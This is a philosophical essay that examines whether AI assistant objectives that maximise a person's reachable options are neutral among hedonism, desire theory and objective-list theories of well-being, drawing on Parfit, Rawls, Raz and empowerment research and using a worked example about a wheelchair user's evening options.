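# Whether maximizing reachable outcomes is neutral among theories of well-being

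## Theories of well-being, option sets and the claim of neutrality

Well-being is the philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person", with pleasure and friendship as examples. Money doesn't qualify, because it is good only for what it buys. Philosophers have never agreed on what does qualify, which is awkward for anybody whose job is to help people, such as a social worker, a welfare ministry or the designer of an AI assistant. Helping someone means making her life go better, and that is hard to do on purpose without some idea of what "better" means.

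One proposal is to let each person decide what is good for her and to enlarge the set of outcomes she can reach. Economists have studied ways of ranking such sets in their work on freedom of choice, and in recent years several groups of AI researchers have built the idea into the objectives of assistive machines. Whether this approach is as neutral among theories of well-being as it appears depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as what counts as one outcome and which outcomes a particular person can in fact reach.

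### Three families of theories

The usual division comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*.

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. A hedonist counts pleasure as good for people even when they would rather not have it. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, describes an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If he feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist must say it is good for him, though later guilt may outweigh it.

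Pleasure is harder to define. Parfit denies that quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share any distinctive feeling. He thinks their common feature is that the person wants the experience while having it. On the variant of hedonism he calls preference-hedonism, the better of two states of mind is the one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. A preference-hedonist would rate the torment higher, whereas an ordinary hedonist has to favor the euphoria.

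Desire theory is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. Some versions count her actual desires, and others count idealized ones, meaning the desires she would have with full knowledge of the alternatives. In both, the desired thing has to happen, and feeling satisfied is not enough. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of people who want to have climbed Everest and would not be content merely to believe that they had. It is also implausible that every desire matters to well-being. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with what seems a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better, so he rejects the unrestricted version and turns to one that counts only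 desires about a person's own life. That version still differs from hedonism, because if a woman wants not to be deceived and her friends deceive her without her ever noticing, desire theorists count this as a loss to her and hedonists do not.

According to objective-list theory, certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The lists differ. Fletcher's has achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty as good things, and deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty as bad things.

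Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in various lawns, though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. On a desire theory, counting grass may well be the best life for him. On an objective-list theory that includes achievement, mathematics is better for him, however little he wants it. A hedonist would compare the lives by how much he would enjoy them, which Parfit does not tell us. Suppose he would most enjoy a life of sunbathing, which he regards as beneath him. Then a different life is best for him on each theory, and a helper who can arrange only one of the three has to choose a theory, knowingly or not.

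Fletcher disputes this division, arguing that hedonism is an objective-list theory with one entry, and that the deeper split is between theories that list what is good for people and theories, like desire theory, that explain why anything is good for them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* also argues against Parfit's scheme, which it calls "now-standard". For a helper who hopes to stay out of the dispute, the exact borders between the families of theories matter less than the disagreements within each one. For example, an ordinary hedonist and a preference-hedonist would have given Freud different advice.

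### Options, and why a helper might count them

An option is an outcome a person can bring about by her own choice. Most people are allowed to run a marathon in under three hours, but this is not an option for them because they are unable to do it. An option set contains all the mutually exclusive options open to a person at a time. Economists also call this an opportunity set or a menu. A restaurant menu illustrates the idea if the diner may order only one dish. If she may order the soup and the fish together, then "soup and fish" is another option in the set. An option-counting objective is the goal of making a person's option set as large as possible by some measure of size. The simplest measure is the number of options. Others give extra weight to variety, or less weight to options the person would probably fail to achieve.

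Keeping options open appeals to anyone unsure which theory of well-being is true. If a helper arranges the grass-counter's life according to one theory and that theory is false, the man may be worse off for the help. A helper who keeps the lawns, the mathematics and the beach all open, and lets the man choose, seems not to rely on any one theory. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, collects similar reasons for wanting a value-neutral way to rank liberties, though he has states and citizens in mind. One reason is that the state's judgements about what is valuable may be wrong. Another is that acting on one's own value judgements is an essential part of a flourishing life. The first reason requires only admitting that one might be mistaken, but the second is already a claim about well-being, which a hedonist need not accept except where autonomy happens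 to be pleasant.

Designers of AI assistants worry, more practically, that a machine will guess wrong about what a person wants and help with the wrong thing. The standard approach is to infer her aims from her behaviour, but people act against their own aims, change them or do not know them, as Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a robot that operates several doors. If it tries to guess the person's goal, it opens door B when she was heading for C. If it tries to increase her empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much her actions can determine later states of her environment, it opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would add nothing, because she does not fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C. So even in this simple example the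 designers had to decide which doors she can use and which destinations are the same.

The most explicit recent statement of the neutrality claim is in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). Its proposed robot "neither knows nor forms beliefs about the actual goals of the humans". The robot instead uses a broad set of possible goals and a model of how people would act if they had them, and it tries to increase people's capability to attain them. Heitzig and Potham treat it as a working hypothesis that such a robot can be both safe and useful without knowing people's goals. On their measure, a person who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so one goal gives zero bits, two give one bit and four give two. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig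 and Potham, 2025), called power, understood as the ability to pursue diverse goals, "essential for wellbeing".

Not knowing people's goals is different from not knowing which theory of well-being is true. A machine that knew everything the grass-counter wanted would still not know whether getting it was good for him. Heitzig and Potham describe power as the capability to bring about any conditions a human might happen to desire, a phrase more natural for a desire theorist than for a hedonist. This may be only a matter of wording, since a goal in their model is a set of states of the world, and every state has to belong to at least one goal. Still, getting from "we do not guess at people's goals" to "we take no side about what is good for them" requires a further argument.

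### The neutrality argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory disagree about which outcomes are good for a person.
2. It is possible to measure the size of a person's option set without ranking the outcomes in it.
3. A larger option set serves a person on every one of these theories.
4. So a helper who enlarges a person's option set takes no side between the theories.

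The grass-counter example is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 is plausible if an option set is like a menu, since a waiter can count the dishes without having tasted any. Garnett finds it too strict, though tempting, to say that a neutral ranking should depend only on the quantity of liberty in a set. Many liberals ask only for neutrality about some substantial range of disputes, which leaves room for some judgements about which liberties are worth more. Garnett still defends a pure count as one component of the ranking.

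Premise 3 connects the measure to well-being. Without it, the measure could be neutral but of no interest, like the number of letters in a person's name, which can also be measured without ranking outcomes. The usual argument for the premise is that nobody has to take an added option, so at worst the option goes unused.

Premise 3 is also ambiguous. It could mean only that adding an option to a set improves it. Even if everybody accepts this, it does not settle which of two different additions is better, a comparison that a helper with limited time or money constantly has to make. To guide her, premise 3 must mean that the larger of any two option sets serves the person better on every theory. This stronger claim is harder to defend because it ranks sets by size and ignores what the options are.

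### Mara's evening

Mara uses a wheelchair, and currently the only thing she can do in the evening is read at home. An assistant can make one addition to her evening options, and she will still be able to read whichever addition it chooses.

- **P** adds six television channels, all nearly identical.
- **Q** adds a choir and a pottery class. The class is up a flight of stairs that she cannot climb.
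- **R** adds four betting sites, on which she would lose her savings.

No two of the resulting sets share anything except the reading, so the agreement that adding an option is an improvement does not help the assistant choose.

A hedonist would ask how each addition would change the pleasure and suffering in Mara's life, which depends on what she would do with it. She might enjoy singing with other people more than her book, or she might drift into leaving the television on all evening and enjoy it less than reading. Betting might excite her for a while, but the hedonist would have to weigh that excitement against her worry once the money was gone. If she looks down on television but enjoys it anyway, the enjoyment still counts, as it does for Fletcher's ascetic.

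A desire theorist would ask what Mara wants. If she most wants to work with clay, Q offers what she wants, but she still cannot get it. If she would be equally content after joining the choir or staying at home, her desires seem to give no answer. Parfit discusses a similar choice, between going to a party and staying in with *King Lear*, where he would regret neither. His answer is to compare how glad he would be of each choice after making it.

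Desire theorists disagree about which desires to count, so the betting sites raise a harder question for them. Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves her every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and then giving her an ample supply. If all her desires count in proportion to their strength, the addiction benefits her, since she gets what she badly wants every day. Parfit finds this implausible. He would rather count only global desires, which concern a person's life, or some part of it, as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Suppose the betting sites gave Mara a strong urge each night to place a bet. A desire theorist who adds up all her desires would count each bet as a gain, to be weighed against her desires to win and to keep her savings, while one who follows Parfit would ask only whether she wants a gambler's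 life.

An objective-list theorist would check the additions against the list. A choir might bring friendship and, with practice, some achievement. Pottery would develop an ability, if Mara could get to the class. Her books may already give her much knowledge, so the answer depends on how much one good weighs against another, a question Fletcher deliberately leaves open for his own list. If loss of liberty is among the bad things, a list theorist might also think Mara's evenings are worse because she has only one thing to do in them. An addition she can use would then benefit her even before she uses it.

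A designer who gave the assistant an option-counting objective would skip all of these questions. She would only need to measure how much each addition enlarges Mara's option set. To do that, she would have to decide whether six near-copies of one channel count as six options, whether a class at the top of a staircase is an option for Mara at all, and whether to count four ways of losing one's savings.

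## What it would mean for the objective to be neutral

The designer of Mara's assistant wants it to take no side between hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory, so we need to know what taking a side would involve. Political philosophers have argued about this at length, because many of them think a liberal state should stay out of its citizens' disputes about how to live. The classic dispute was over religion. According to *The Neutrality of the State*, people held their beliefs passionately and nobody could settle the truth to everyone's satisfaction, so liberals came to argue that the state had no right to endorse any answer.

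### Neutral among whom, and about what

Garnett, adapting a formulation by Gerald Gaus, defines neutrality relative to a set of citizens and a set of disputes. A state action is neutral if and only if it does not treat those citizens differently on the basis of those disputes. An action can therefore be neutral about one dispute but not another. Suppose a town council spends its whole leisure budget on a library because it thinks reading is better for people than swimming. The budget is not neutral between readers and swimmers, but if every member may borrow any five books, the lending rule is neutral between members who disagree about whether novels are worth more than histories.

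When the definition is applied to the option-counting objective, the citizens are the people an assistant helps, and the disputes are those between the three families of theories. A convinced hedonist who gives all her clients as much pleasure as she can treats them all the same, but she has still taken a side, as has a state church that welcomes every citizen. So "differently" has to mean differently by the clients' own standards. The hedonist does treat her clients differently in this sense, because she gives some of them what they regard as good for them and gives others something they regard as irrelevant to their good.

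The definition also permits a helper to make many assumptions. She may assume that Mara's life matters as much as her neighbour's, since none of the three theories denies it. She may also take a position on a dispute within one family of theories, such as whether Freud was better off thinking in torment, and still be neutral between the families.

### Reasons, aims and effects

Garnett leaves open whether neutrality should apply to an action's justification, aim or effects. Bruce Ackerman's definition, quoted in The New York Review of Books, applies to justification. It rules out any reason that requires a power holder to assert that his conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, but it does not restrict an action's effects.

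Suppose the designer of Mara's assistant has no idea which theory of well-being is true, and so tells it to add as many options as its budget allows. Neither her reason nor her aim favours a theory. But television channels are cheaper than choirs, so the assistant buys channels for all its users, who spend more of their evenings watching them. Easy enjoyment becomes more common and achievement rarer, which a hedonist may welcome and an objective-list theorist may regret. The objective is therefore neutral in its justification and aim, but not in its effects. If a second designer, a convinced hedonist, installed the same objective because she thinks people enjoy having choices, her assistant would behave identically, but the objective's justification would favour hedonism.

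An aim can also favour one side when the reason for it does not. A government might try to strengthen one church because it expects a single strong church to keep the peace, without any view on whether the church's doctrine is true.

Neutrality of effect is too strict a standard for a helper, since almost any help makes some lives easier to lead than others. Neutrality of reasons and aims is too weak a standard, because a designer who has never heard of the dispute, or who decides by rolling dice, meets it automatically. It is more informative to examine what the measure itself implies about well-being and what someone has to believe in order to use it.

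### Value-free, value-neutral and value-independent measures

The political philosopher Ian Carter has proposed a useful distinction here, which van der Bijl (2019) sets out with Carter's definitions and tests on examples in *Ethical detachment in defining freedom*.

A concept is *value-free* if its definition contains no evaluative terms. On Hillel Steiner's value-free definition of unfreedom, a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible for him to do it. Some people would count only morally wrong constraints, so on their definition a man whose friend accidentally locked him in the basement is not unfree. Their definition is not value-free, because applying it requires judging what is wrong.

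A concept is *value-neutral* if using it does not imply that any one of several contrasting ethical views is better than the others. Carter's example is John Rawls's idea of justice as equal liberty. Its definition is full of evaluative terms, but people whose values otherwise differ can share it.

A concept is *value-independent* if its definition can be justified without appealing to ethical considerations. A zoologist's concept of a lion is value-independent, but Carter doubts that any concept of freedom is. He also denies that a concept can be neutral between all conceivable ethical views, so he, like Garnett, treats neutrality as always relative to some set of views.

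A value-free measure can easily favor one theory of well-being over others. "Minutes of pleasure per evening" contains no evaluative term, but a helper who ranks Mara's evenings by it is following hedonism. The second premise of the neutrality argument is that we can measure the size of an option set without ranking the outcomes in it. This is mostly a claim about value-freeness, and it does not by itself establish that the measure is neutral when somebody uses it to decide how to help.

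A measure can also be neutral even if someone chose it for evaluative reasons. An official who counts each ballot once is acting on a belief in political equality, but her total does not imply that the winner is the better candidate. Carter defends his measure of freedom in a similar way. He would measure freedom by how much physical change a person can make to her environment, and Garnett reports that he justifies this from a perspective, familiar from John Stuart Mill, that values autonomy and progress. Carter argues that the measure still does not imply that any way of life is better than another. However, the economist Robert Sugden denies that any measure of opportunity can be neutral enough for a follower of Mill.

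This defence works less well when the dispute is about well-being. A helper may count Mara's options in the belief that directing one's own life is part of what makes it go well. The helper's count does not rank choirs above television, but it rests on a premise that a hedonist rejects. Garnett calls neutrality "second-level" when the justification for being neutral is itself neutral. Liberals disagree about whether a state needs this, and he takes no position. A helper who claims to take no side about well-being seems to need it, because otherwise she takes a side when she chooses what to measure, even if she does not rank the outcomes.

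### Five reasons for neutrality

Garnett gives five reasons for wanting a neutral state: fallibility (the risk of error), autonomy (the value of acting on one's own judgement), knowledge, progress and reciprocity. He allows that some of these reasons may themselves be neutral but doesn't say which. When the disputes are between the three theories of well-being, the reasons differ greatly in how neutral they are.

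Fallibility is the easiest reason for neutrality to share, since adherents of any theory can admit that they might be mistaken, but it is less clear how much neutrality it supports. Garnett cites Matthew Kramer's reply that people's judgements about the importance of particular freedoms are very often correct, and concludes that the risk of error is a reason for neutrality about some disputes but not all. A helper who doubts her own theory could also hedge by looking for an evening activity that is good on every theory, such as a choir that Mara wants to join, would enjoy and would make friends in. She could then add the choir without counting reachable outcomes.

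The argument from progress is that we all benefit from the discoveries people make when they are free to experiment with ways of living. A hedonist can count the benefit as new pleasures, a desire theorist as new things to want and get, and an objective-list theorist as new kinds of achievement. But the experimenter may lose. If Mara bets away her savings, her neighbours learn something from it, but she is poorer. So the argument gives a society a reason to leave many options open, but it is only a weak reason to think that more options are better for the person who has them.

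Reciprocity is the principle that it is illegitimate to coerce others for reasons they reasonably reject. Adherents of all three theories of well-being can accept it, because it is a claim about the use of power. A strict utilitarian might refuse to treat it as basic, but a hedonist need not be a utilitarian. Sen and Williams (1982) point out in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that utilitarianism adds further claims to its account of welfare, including that consequences determine which actions are right. Reciprocity has little bearing on an assistant that only adds options, because such an assistant coerces nobody. It would matter more if the assistant blocked the betting sites, or if taxpayers had to pay for the choir.

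The argument from knowledge is that even true beliefs about value are not knowledge unless other people can challenge them, in practice as well as in theory. Knowledge is on Parfit's sample list of things that are good in themselves, so a theorist who accepts that list has a direct reason to want people to encounter ways of life they disapprove of. A hedonist has a reason to want this only if the knowledge leads to more pleasure, and a desire theorist only if the person wants the knowledge or needs it to get other things she wants.

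The theories disagree most about autonomy, and hedonists are not the only ones who may deny that it is good in itself. A desire theorist can value it for people who want to run their own lives, but Mara might prefer to have somebody else plan her evenings. Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, and they give the example of a person who lacks the courage to desire freedom under a severely oppressive regime. A theorist who counts only actual desires can say that this person's lack of freedom frustrates her other desires, but not that it is bad for her in itself. Even objective-list theorists disagree. Parfit's sample list includes the loss of liberty among the bad things, while Fletcher's list mentions neither liberty nor autonomy. This disagreement is awkward for the option-counting objective, because autonomy is the one of the five reasons that most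 directly makes having options good for the person who has them.

### The precedent of Rawls's primary goods

The closest precedent for the objective is in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles of justice people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their class, their talents or even their "conceptions of the good", meaning their views of what is worth pursuing in life. Rawls argues that they can still prefer one society to another, because they can prefer more *primary goods*, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful whatever else a person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry describes income and wealth as "all-purpose means".

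A conception of the good overlaps with a theory of well-being, but the two are not quite the same, since a person can devote herself to a cause without thinking it makes her own life go better. *The Theory of Justice as Fairness* explains that for Rawls happiness is one end among several, so someone who believes a happy life is the best kind of life holds a different conception of the good from someone who puts integrity first. If a list of means could be neutral among all such conceptions, a measure of options might be neutral among theories of well-being for the same reason.

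Two critics denied as early as 1973 that Rawls's list of primary goods was neutral. Rawls assumes that people behind the veil prefer more primary goods to fewer. In *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz argued that this assumption would help produce a society founded on a preference for more wealth, and that someone who turned out to be a socialist once the veil was lifted could not accept such a society. In *Rawls on Justice* (1973), Thomas Nagel objected that the concept of primary goods is biased towards individualism. As Adrian Piper summarizes the objection in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, the concept works against conceptions of the good that depend on people's relations with one another. A person who holds such a conception could find, after the veil is lifted, that she has committed herself to arrangements that violate her deepest convictions.

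Both objections can succeed even if everybody has some use for money and liberty. Means and options that are useful for every plan of life may still be much more useful for some plans than for others. Mara can watch television alone, but she can sing in a choir only if other people keep coming to it. An assistant that expands each user's options separately will be able to supply solitary options more easily, so it will help users who prefer company less than those who like to be alone.

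Rawls had anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that some people, for religious or other reasons, might not want more primary goods, and replied that nobody has to take more than she wants. This is also the reasoning behind the claim that an unwanted option can go unused. It is a fair answer to an ascetic worried about her own wealth, but Schwartz's socialist objects to the kind of society she would have to live in, and turning down her own share does not change what everyone else has.

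Rawls responds again to the charge of individualism in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, where he says it is a misunderstanding to think that his theory can use only instrumental goods or must leave all other goods to individual choice. Primary goods are one of five ideas of the good in the theory, and two of the others, the political virtues and the good of a well-ordered political society, are not about private plans. He also changed his justification for the list of primary goods. Goods had originally qualified simply because everyone finds them useful, but in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate in society over a complete life.

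Rawls also did not promise neutrality of effect, under which every way of life would do equally well. *Liberalism, Primary Goods* reports his view that doctrines that fail to win citizens' support have no claim to preferential treatment from the state, and that such treatment would be sectarian.

These replies may be adequate for a theory of justice, but they are not much use to Mara's assistant. Rawls can appeal to an ideal of citizenship because he is asking what citizens may claim from one another. A hedonist can agree that everyone is entitled to a fair share of liberty and income and still deny that a larger share makes a life go better unless it brings more pleasure. The neutrality argument requires larger option sets to be better for the person on every theory of well-being, and an ideal of free and equal citizenship cannot show that they are.

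### Two tests

To find out whether a way of measuring option sets is neutral between the three theories, one can ask two questions about it.

1. *The acceptance test:* would adherents of all three theories accept the ranking it produces?
2. *The premise test:* does any step of the measurement need a premise that one of them rejects?

Accepting a ranking, in the acceptance test, means agreeing that the higher-ranked set serves the person better, given the same facts about her. Willingness to live with the ranking as a fair compromise is not enough. If it were, a hedonist who accepts her share of primary goods would count as agreeing that they are good for her. The "steps" in the premise test include every decision the designer has to make, such as whether to count six near-copies of a channel as six options. Each family of theories has several versions, so a measure that only some hedonists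 reject is neutral over a narrower range of disputes than one that all of them accept.

A measure can pass either test and fail the other. Drawing lots among Mara's three additions requires no premise about well-being, so it passes the premise test, but it fails the acceptance test because nobody would accept the result as showing which addition is best for her. Now suppose Mara wants to join the choir, would enjoy it and would make friends there. Adherents of all three theories would agree that reading and the choir together are better for her than reading alone. A helper who reached that ranking by assuming that autonomy is good in itself would pass the acceptance test but fail the premise test.

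## Whether more options are better on every theory

Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists might all agree that adding an option to Mara's set makes it no worse. The general principle, called *monotonicity*, is that adding an option never makes an option set worse. *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, gives the familiar reason that nobody has to take an added option. Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher whose article the class was discussing, thinks the principle is false.

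### The dominance argument

To see where the principle could fail, we need an exact version of the reasoning. Take any theory of well-being, and let $v(x)$ be how good outcome $x$ is for the person on that theory. The dominance argument has three premises:

- *Menu independence:* $v(x)$ depends only on $x$, and not on what else she could have chosen.
- *Best choice:* from any option set, she picks an option with the highest $v$.
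- *Costless choice:* having options and choosing among them takes nothing away from her well-being.

The conclusion is that if set $T$ contains every option in set $S$, she is at least as well off with $T$ as with $S$. The proof takes two lines:

1. By best choice and costless choice, her well-being is $\max_{x \in S} v(x)$ if she has $S$, and $\max_{x \in T} v(x)$ if she has $T$.
2. Every option in $S$ is also in $T$, with the same value by menu independence, so the second maximum is at least as large as the first.

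The dominance argument shows that adding an option does no harm, but not that it does any good. If Mara keeps choosing what she chose before, she gains nothing. As Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice*, standard economics accepts this consequence. Economists usually value a consumer's budget set, meaning all the bundles of goods she can afford, only by the bundle she buys. If all the other bundles disappeared, they would regard her as just as well off as before. So a helper who relies on the dominance argument can promise that six television channels won't hurt Mara, but if she always prefers her book, the argument implies that the channels do nothing for her.

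### Harm from options nobody takes

The assumption that having another option does no harm is often false, even for people who never make mistakes. *Against the Right to Die*, an essay on euthanasia, assumes that patients never choose wrongly and argues that having the option to die could still harm some of them. It draws on simpler cases from Dworkin and the economist Thomas Schelling. A night cashier in a convenience store is better off unable to open the safe, because robbers then have less reason to threaten him. A union leader whose members refuse to approve a pay cut may get a better deal than one who is free to offer a cut. Both men may be worse off with the option even if they choose perfectly, because other people treat them differently once they have it.

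We could describe the cashier's case in two ways. Either having the new option has a disadvantage, or the new option has removed an old one, a quiet night at the till, so that his new option set does not contain all his old options. The dominance argument does not apply on either description. This does not favour any theory of well-being, since being robbed at gunpoint is unpleasant, unwanted and not on any objective list of goods.

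Menu independence can fail too. Before a person is invited to a dinner party, she can stay home without refusing anyone. Once she is invited, she can stay home only by refusing, which may be awkward enough that she would rather go, while wishing that nobody had asked her. Mara could have the same trouble if the assistant told the choir that she was free in the evenings, because staying in with her book would then mean turning people down. The offer might also suggest to her that she seems lonely. A defender of the argument could treat "reading" and "reading after turning the choir down" as different outcomes, each with a fixed value. This restores menu independence, but then the invitation replaces one outcome with another instead of only adding one.

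Choosing can also be tiring or worrying in itself, though writers on the subject disagree about whether very long menus make people less happy.

An assistant could avoid some of these harms by adding options discreetly. This is easier with television channels than with choirs, because a choir's members may mind if Mara ignores them.

### A quiet job and a prestigious one

The best-choice premise causes more trouble for neutrality, because "best" means best on whichever theory we are considering. Suppose a woman can have a quiet job, and then a prestigious one becomes available as well. The jobs have these values for her:

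| | Pleasure | Desire satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet job | 6 | 4 |
| Prestigious job | 3 | 8 |

If she follows her desires, she takes the prestigious job. A desire theorist will say that the new option doubled her well-being, from 4 to 8. A hedonist will say that it halved her pleasure, from 6 to 3, and that she would have been better off if she had never been offered the second job.

The example also works in reverse. A woman who has only the prestigious job, and who chooses whatever gives her more pleasure, will switch when the quiet one becomes available. Her pleasure doubles and her desire satisfaction halves, so the desire theorist thinks the new option made her worse off. The pleasure and desire numbers don't need a common scale, because each theorist uses only one set.

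This generalizes to any two theories that rank some pair of options in opposite orders. If a person has both options, then whichever she chooses, one of the theories will rank it below the other. On that theory she would have been better off with only the other option, so monotonicity fails. The woman in the example need not be weak-willed or mistaken about either job, so her case differs from temptation, where a person chooses badly by her own standards. An objective-list theorist can make a similar complaint about Rawls's grass-counter, who might have done the mathematics if there had been no lawns.

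The best-choice premise can therefore be true on each theory separately, for a person who chooses by that theory. Where the theories disagree about which option is best, it cannot be true on all of them for one person, such as Mara. The hedonist's and the desire theorist's monotonicity claims are about people with different motivations.

### Whether people are right about their own good

One natural reply is that people are roughly right about what is good for them. They often want jobs they would enjoy, for example, and a helper may be satisfied if adding options usually benefits people. Adding options on that basis seems reasonable for many ordinary choices, but theories of well-being don't all support it equally well.

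The assumption that people choose what is best for them fits a theory of actual desires best. If a person chooses what she most wants, and getting what she most wants is best for her, then her choice is best for her almost by definition. She can still be wrong if she misunderstands what an option involves. She can also be wrong if only her global desires count, as Parfit prefers, because she may want to place a bet tonight without wanting a gambler's life. If her idealized desires count, we must also assume that she would want the same things if she were fully informed.

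A hedonist who uses the reply must make two empirical claims, that people can predict what they will enjoy and that they choose accordingly. The woman who takes the prestigious job may predict her enjoyment perfectly but care more about prestige. An objective-list theorist needs people to value the right things in roughly the right proportions, but the grass-counter does not.

The reply also cannot do much to support neutrality. If people choose what they most desire, they will miss the most pleasant option whenever they desire something else more. So people can choose roughly right on every theory only to the extent that the theories roughly agree about which options are best. Where the theories agree, a helper who follows any one of them will give much the same help.

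Robert Sugden does not rely on the best-choice premise. *Taking psychology seriously* describes his view, from *The Community of Advantage* (2018), that more opportunity is in each individual's interest even if her decisions reveal no well-ordered preferences. But this assumes the conclusion of the dominance argument, and a hedonist who has seen the woman lose half her pleasure has no reason to accept it. *Taking psychology seriously* raises a different objection. Sugden cares about people's sense of being in control of their actions, and the paper argues that this requires certain capabilities as well as opportunities.

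### Sets that do not contain one another

Even if all three premises of the dominance argument hold, the argument ranks two option sets only when one contains the other, so it leaves P, Q and R unranked.

Most cases are like this. P, Q and R include twelve possible additions between them, if we count the pottery class. Mara could in principle have any combination of these alongside her reading, which makes $2^{12} = 4096$ option sets and about 8.4 million pairs of sets. If one set contains the other, each addition is in both sets, in neither, or only in the larger one, which gives $3^{12}$ combinations. Subtracting the $2^{12}$ cases where the two sets are identical leaves 527,345 pairs, or about 6% of the total, and the dominance argument does not rank the other 94%.

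The assistant can choose only one of P, Q and R, so if it maximizes the size of option sets, it has to compare sets that the argument leaves unranked. This would not matter if it could make all twelve additions, because the full set contains every other set.

The proof uses a complete ranking, since it values each set by its best member, but which member is best depends on $v$, and so on the theory. The only comparisons that hold for every possible $v$ are those in which one set contains the other, because if one set has an option that the other lacks, some possible $v$ ranks that option above everything in the other set. Since there are only three families of theories to satisfy, they may agree on more comparisons than these, and all three may favour Q if the choir suits Mara well enough. However, the assistant could discover this only by evaluating the outcomes, which its designer hoped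 to avoid.

The designer could instead give every option a positive weight and add up the weights. Any such sum is compatible with the dominance argument, because a set that contains another always gets a higher total. If all the weights are equal, P ranks first with its six channels. If the choir has a weight of ten and every other option has a weight of one, Q ranks first. If each betting site has a weight of five and everything else has a weight of one, R ranks first. The dominance argument doesn't favor any of these weightings, so the designer needs another reason to choose one.

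### Whether having options is good in itself

One possible reason is that having options is good for a person even if she never uses them. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) explains that more freedom is always better, other things being equal, if freedom is also valuable in itself, but not if it matters only because it helps us pursue particular ends. A helper who thinks freedom is valuable in itself no longer has to admit that unused channels do nothing for Mara.

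According to hedonism, having options has no value in itself. Suppose two women spend identical evenings at home with identical feelings, but one could have gone out and the other's door was locked without her knowing. A hedonist has to rate the evenings equally. The hedonist can count the pleasure of feeling free, but the woman behind the locked door had that too.

On a desire theory, having options is good in itself only for people who want to have them, and they may want only certain kinds. A woman may care a great deal about choosing her own husband and not at all about how many brands of tea she can buy. On an objective-list theory, having options can be good in itself for everyone, but only if the list includes autonomy or liberty.

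Gustafsson (2019) challenges even that move. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice is valuable in itself. One is that a set of options has some of this value if rational people could differ about which option is best. Another is that adding an option does not increase this value if any rational person must prefer it less than those already available. Gustafsson shows that the five conditions cannot all be true, and concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. A list theorist can reject one of the conditions instead. But if she rejects the one about inferior options, she has to accept that an option nobody could rationally prefer may still make a person better off merely by being available.

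### Raz on autonomy

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) contains the most influential account of why autonomy needs options. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz illustrates the second condition with a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to survive. His choices are all trivial, and nobody would say he is running his own life.

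Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, sets out Raz's test for an adequate range of options. People have innate drives to move around, exercise their bodies, stimulate their senses, engage their imagination and affection, and occupy their minds. An autonomous person needs options that let her exercise all these capacities over her life, or leave any of them undeveloped if she chooses. The test depends much more on what the options are than on their number. Mara's reading already occupies her mind and engages her imagination. A choir would also engage her affection, while six more channels would mostly repeat what she has. But the test applies to a whole life, so if Mara's days are full of friends and activity, her range may be adequate without any addition.

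Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good, and that a person needs only morally acceptable options to be autonomous. On this view, an assistant cannot tell how much a new option adds to valuable autonomy without judging whether the option is worth pursuing. Wall argues in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* that these claims are too strong. He accepts that pursuing something worthless does not help a person, but thinks immoral options may sometimes matter. He uses Bernard Williams's portrait of Gauguin, who abandoned his family to paint in Polynesia. Even if leaving them was wrong, painting was a worthwhile pursuit, and Wall thinks Gauguin had an interest in being able to leave.

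Wall, who assumes that autonomy is an objective good, has other objections to Raz's test. An Old Order Amish community seems to pass it, since its members have plenty to do with their bodies, minds and affections, but Wall does not think the community supports autonomy. The test is also the same for everyone, whereas people come to depend on particular options. A man who has built his life around a family farm may no longer be able to live on his own terms if the market drives it out of business. If twenty other jobs opened up nearby, an assistant that counted his options would still record a gain of nineteen.

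Wall also thinks that adequacy is too low a standard, because someone with an adequate range of options may still benefit from another that interests him. But he denies that more options are always better, even when they are scored on variety as well as number. Running one's own life includes making commitments, such as marriage, that permanently close off options, and a helper who always wanted the largest possible set would have to count each of these commitments as a setback.

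### Fasting and starving

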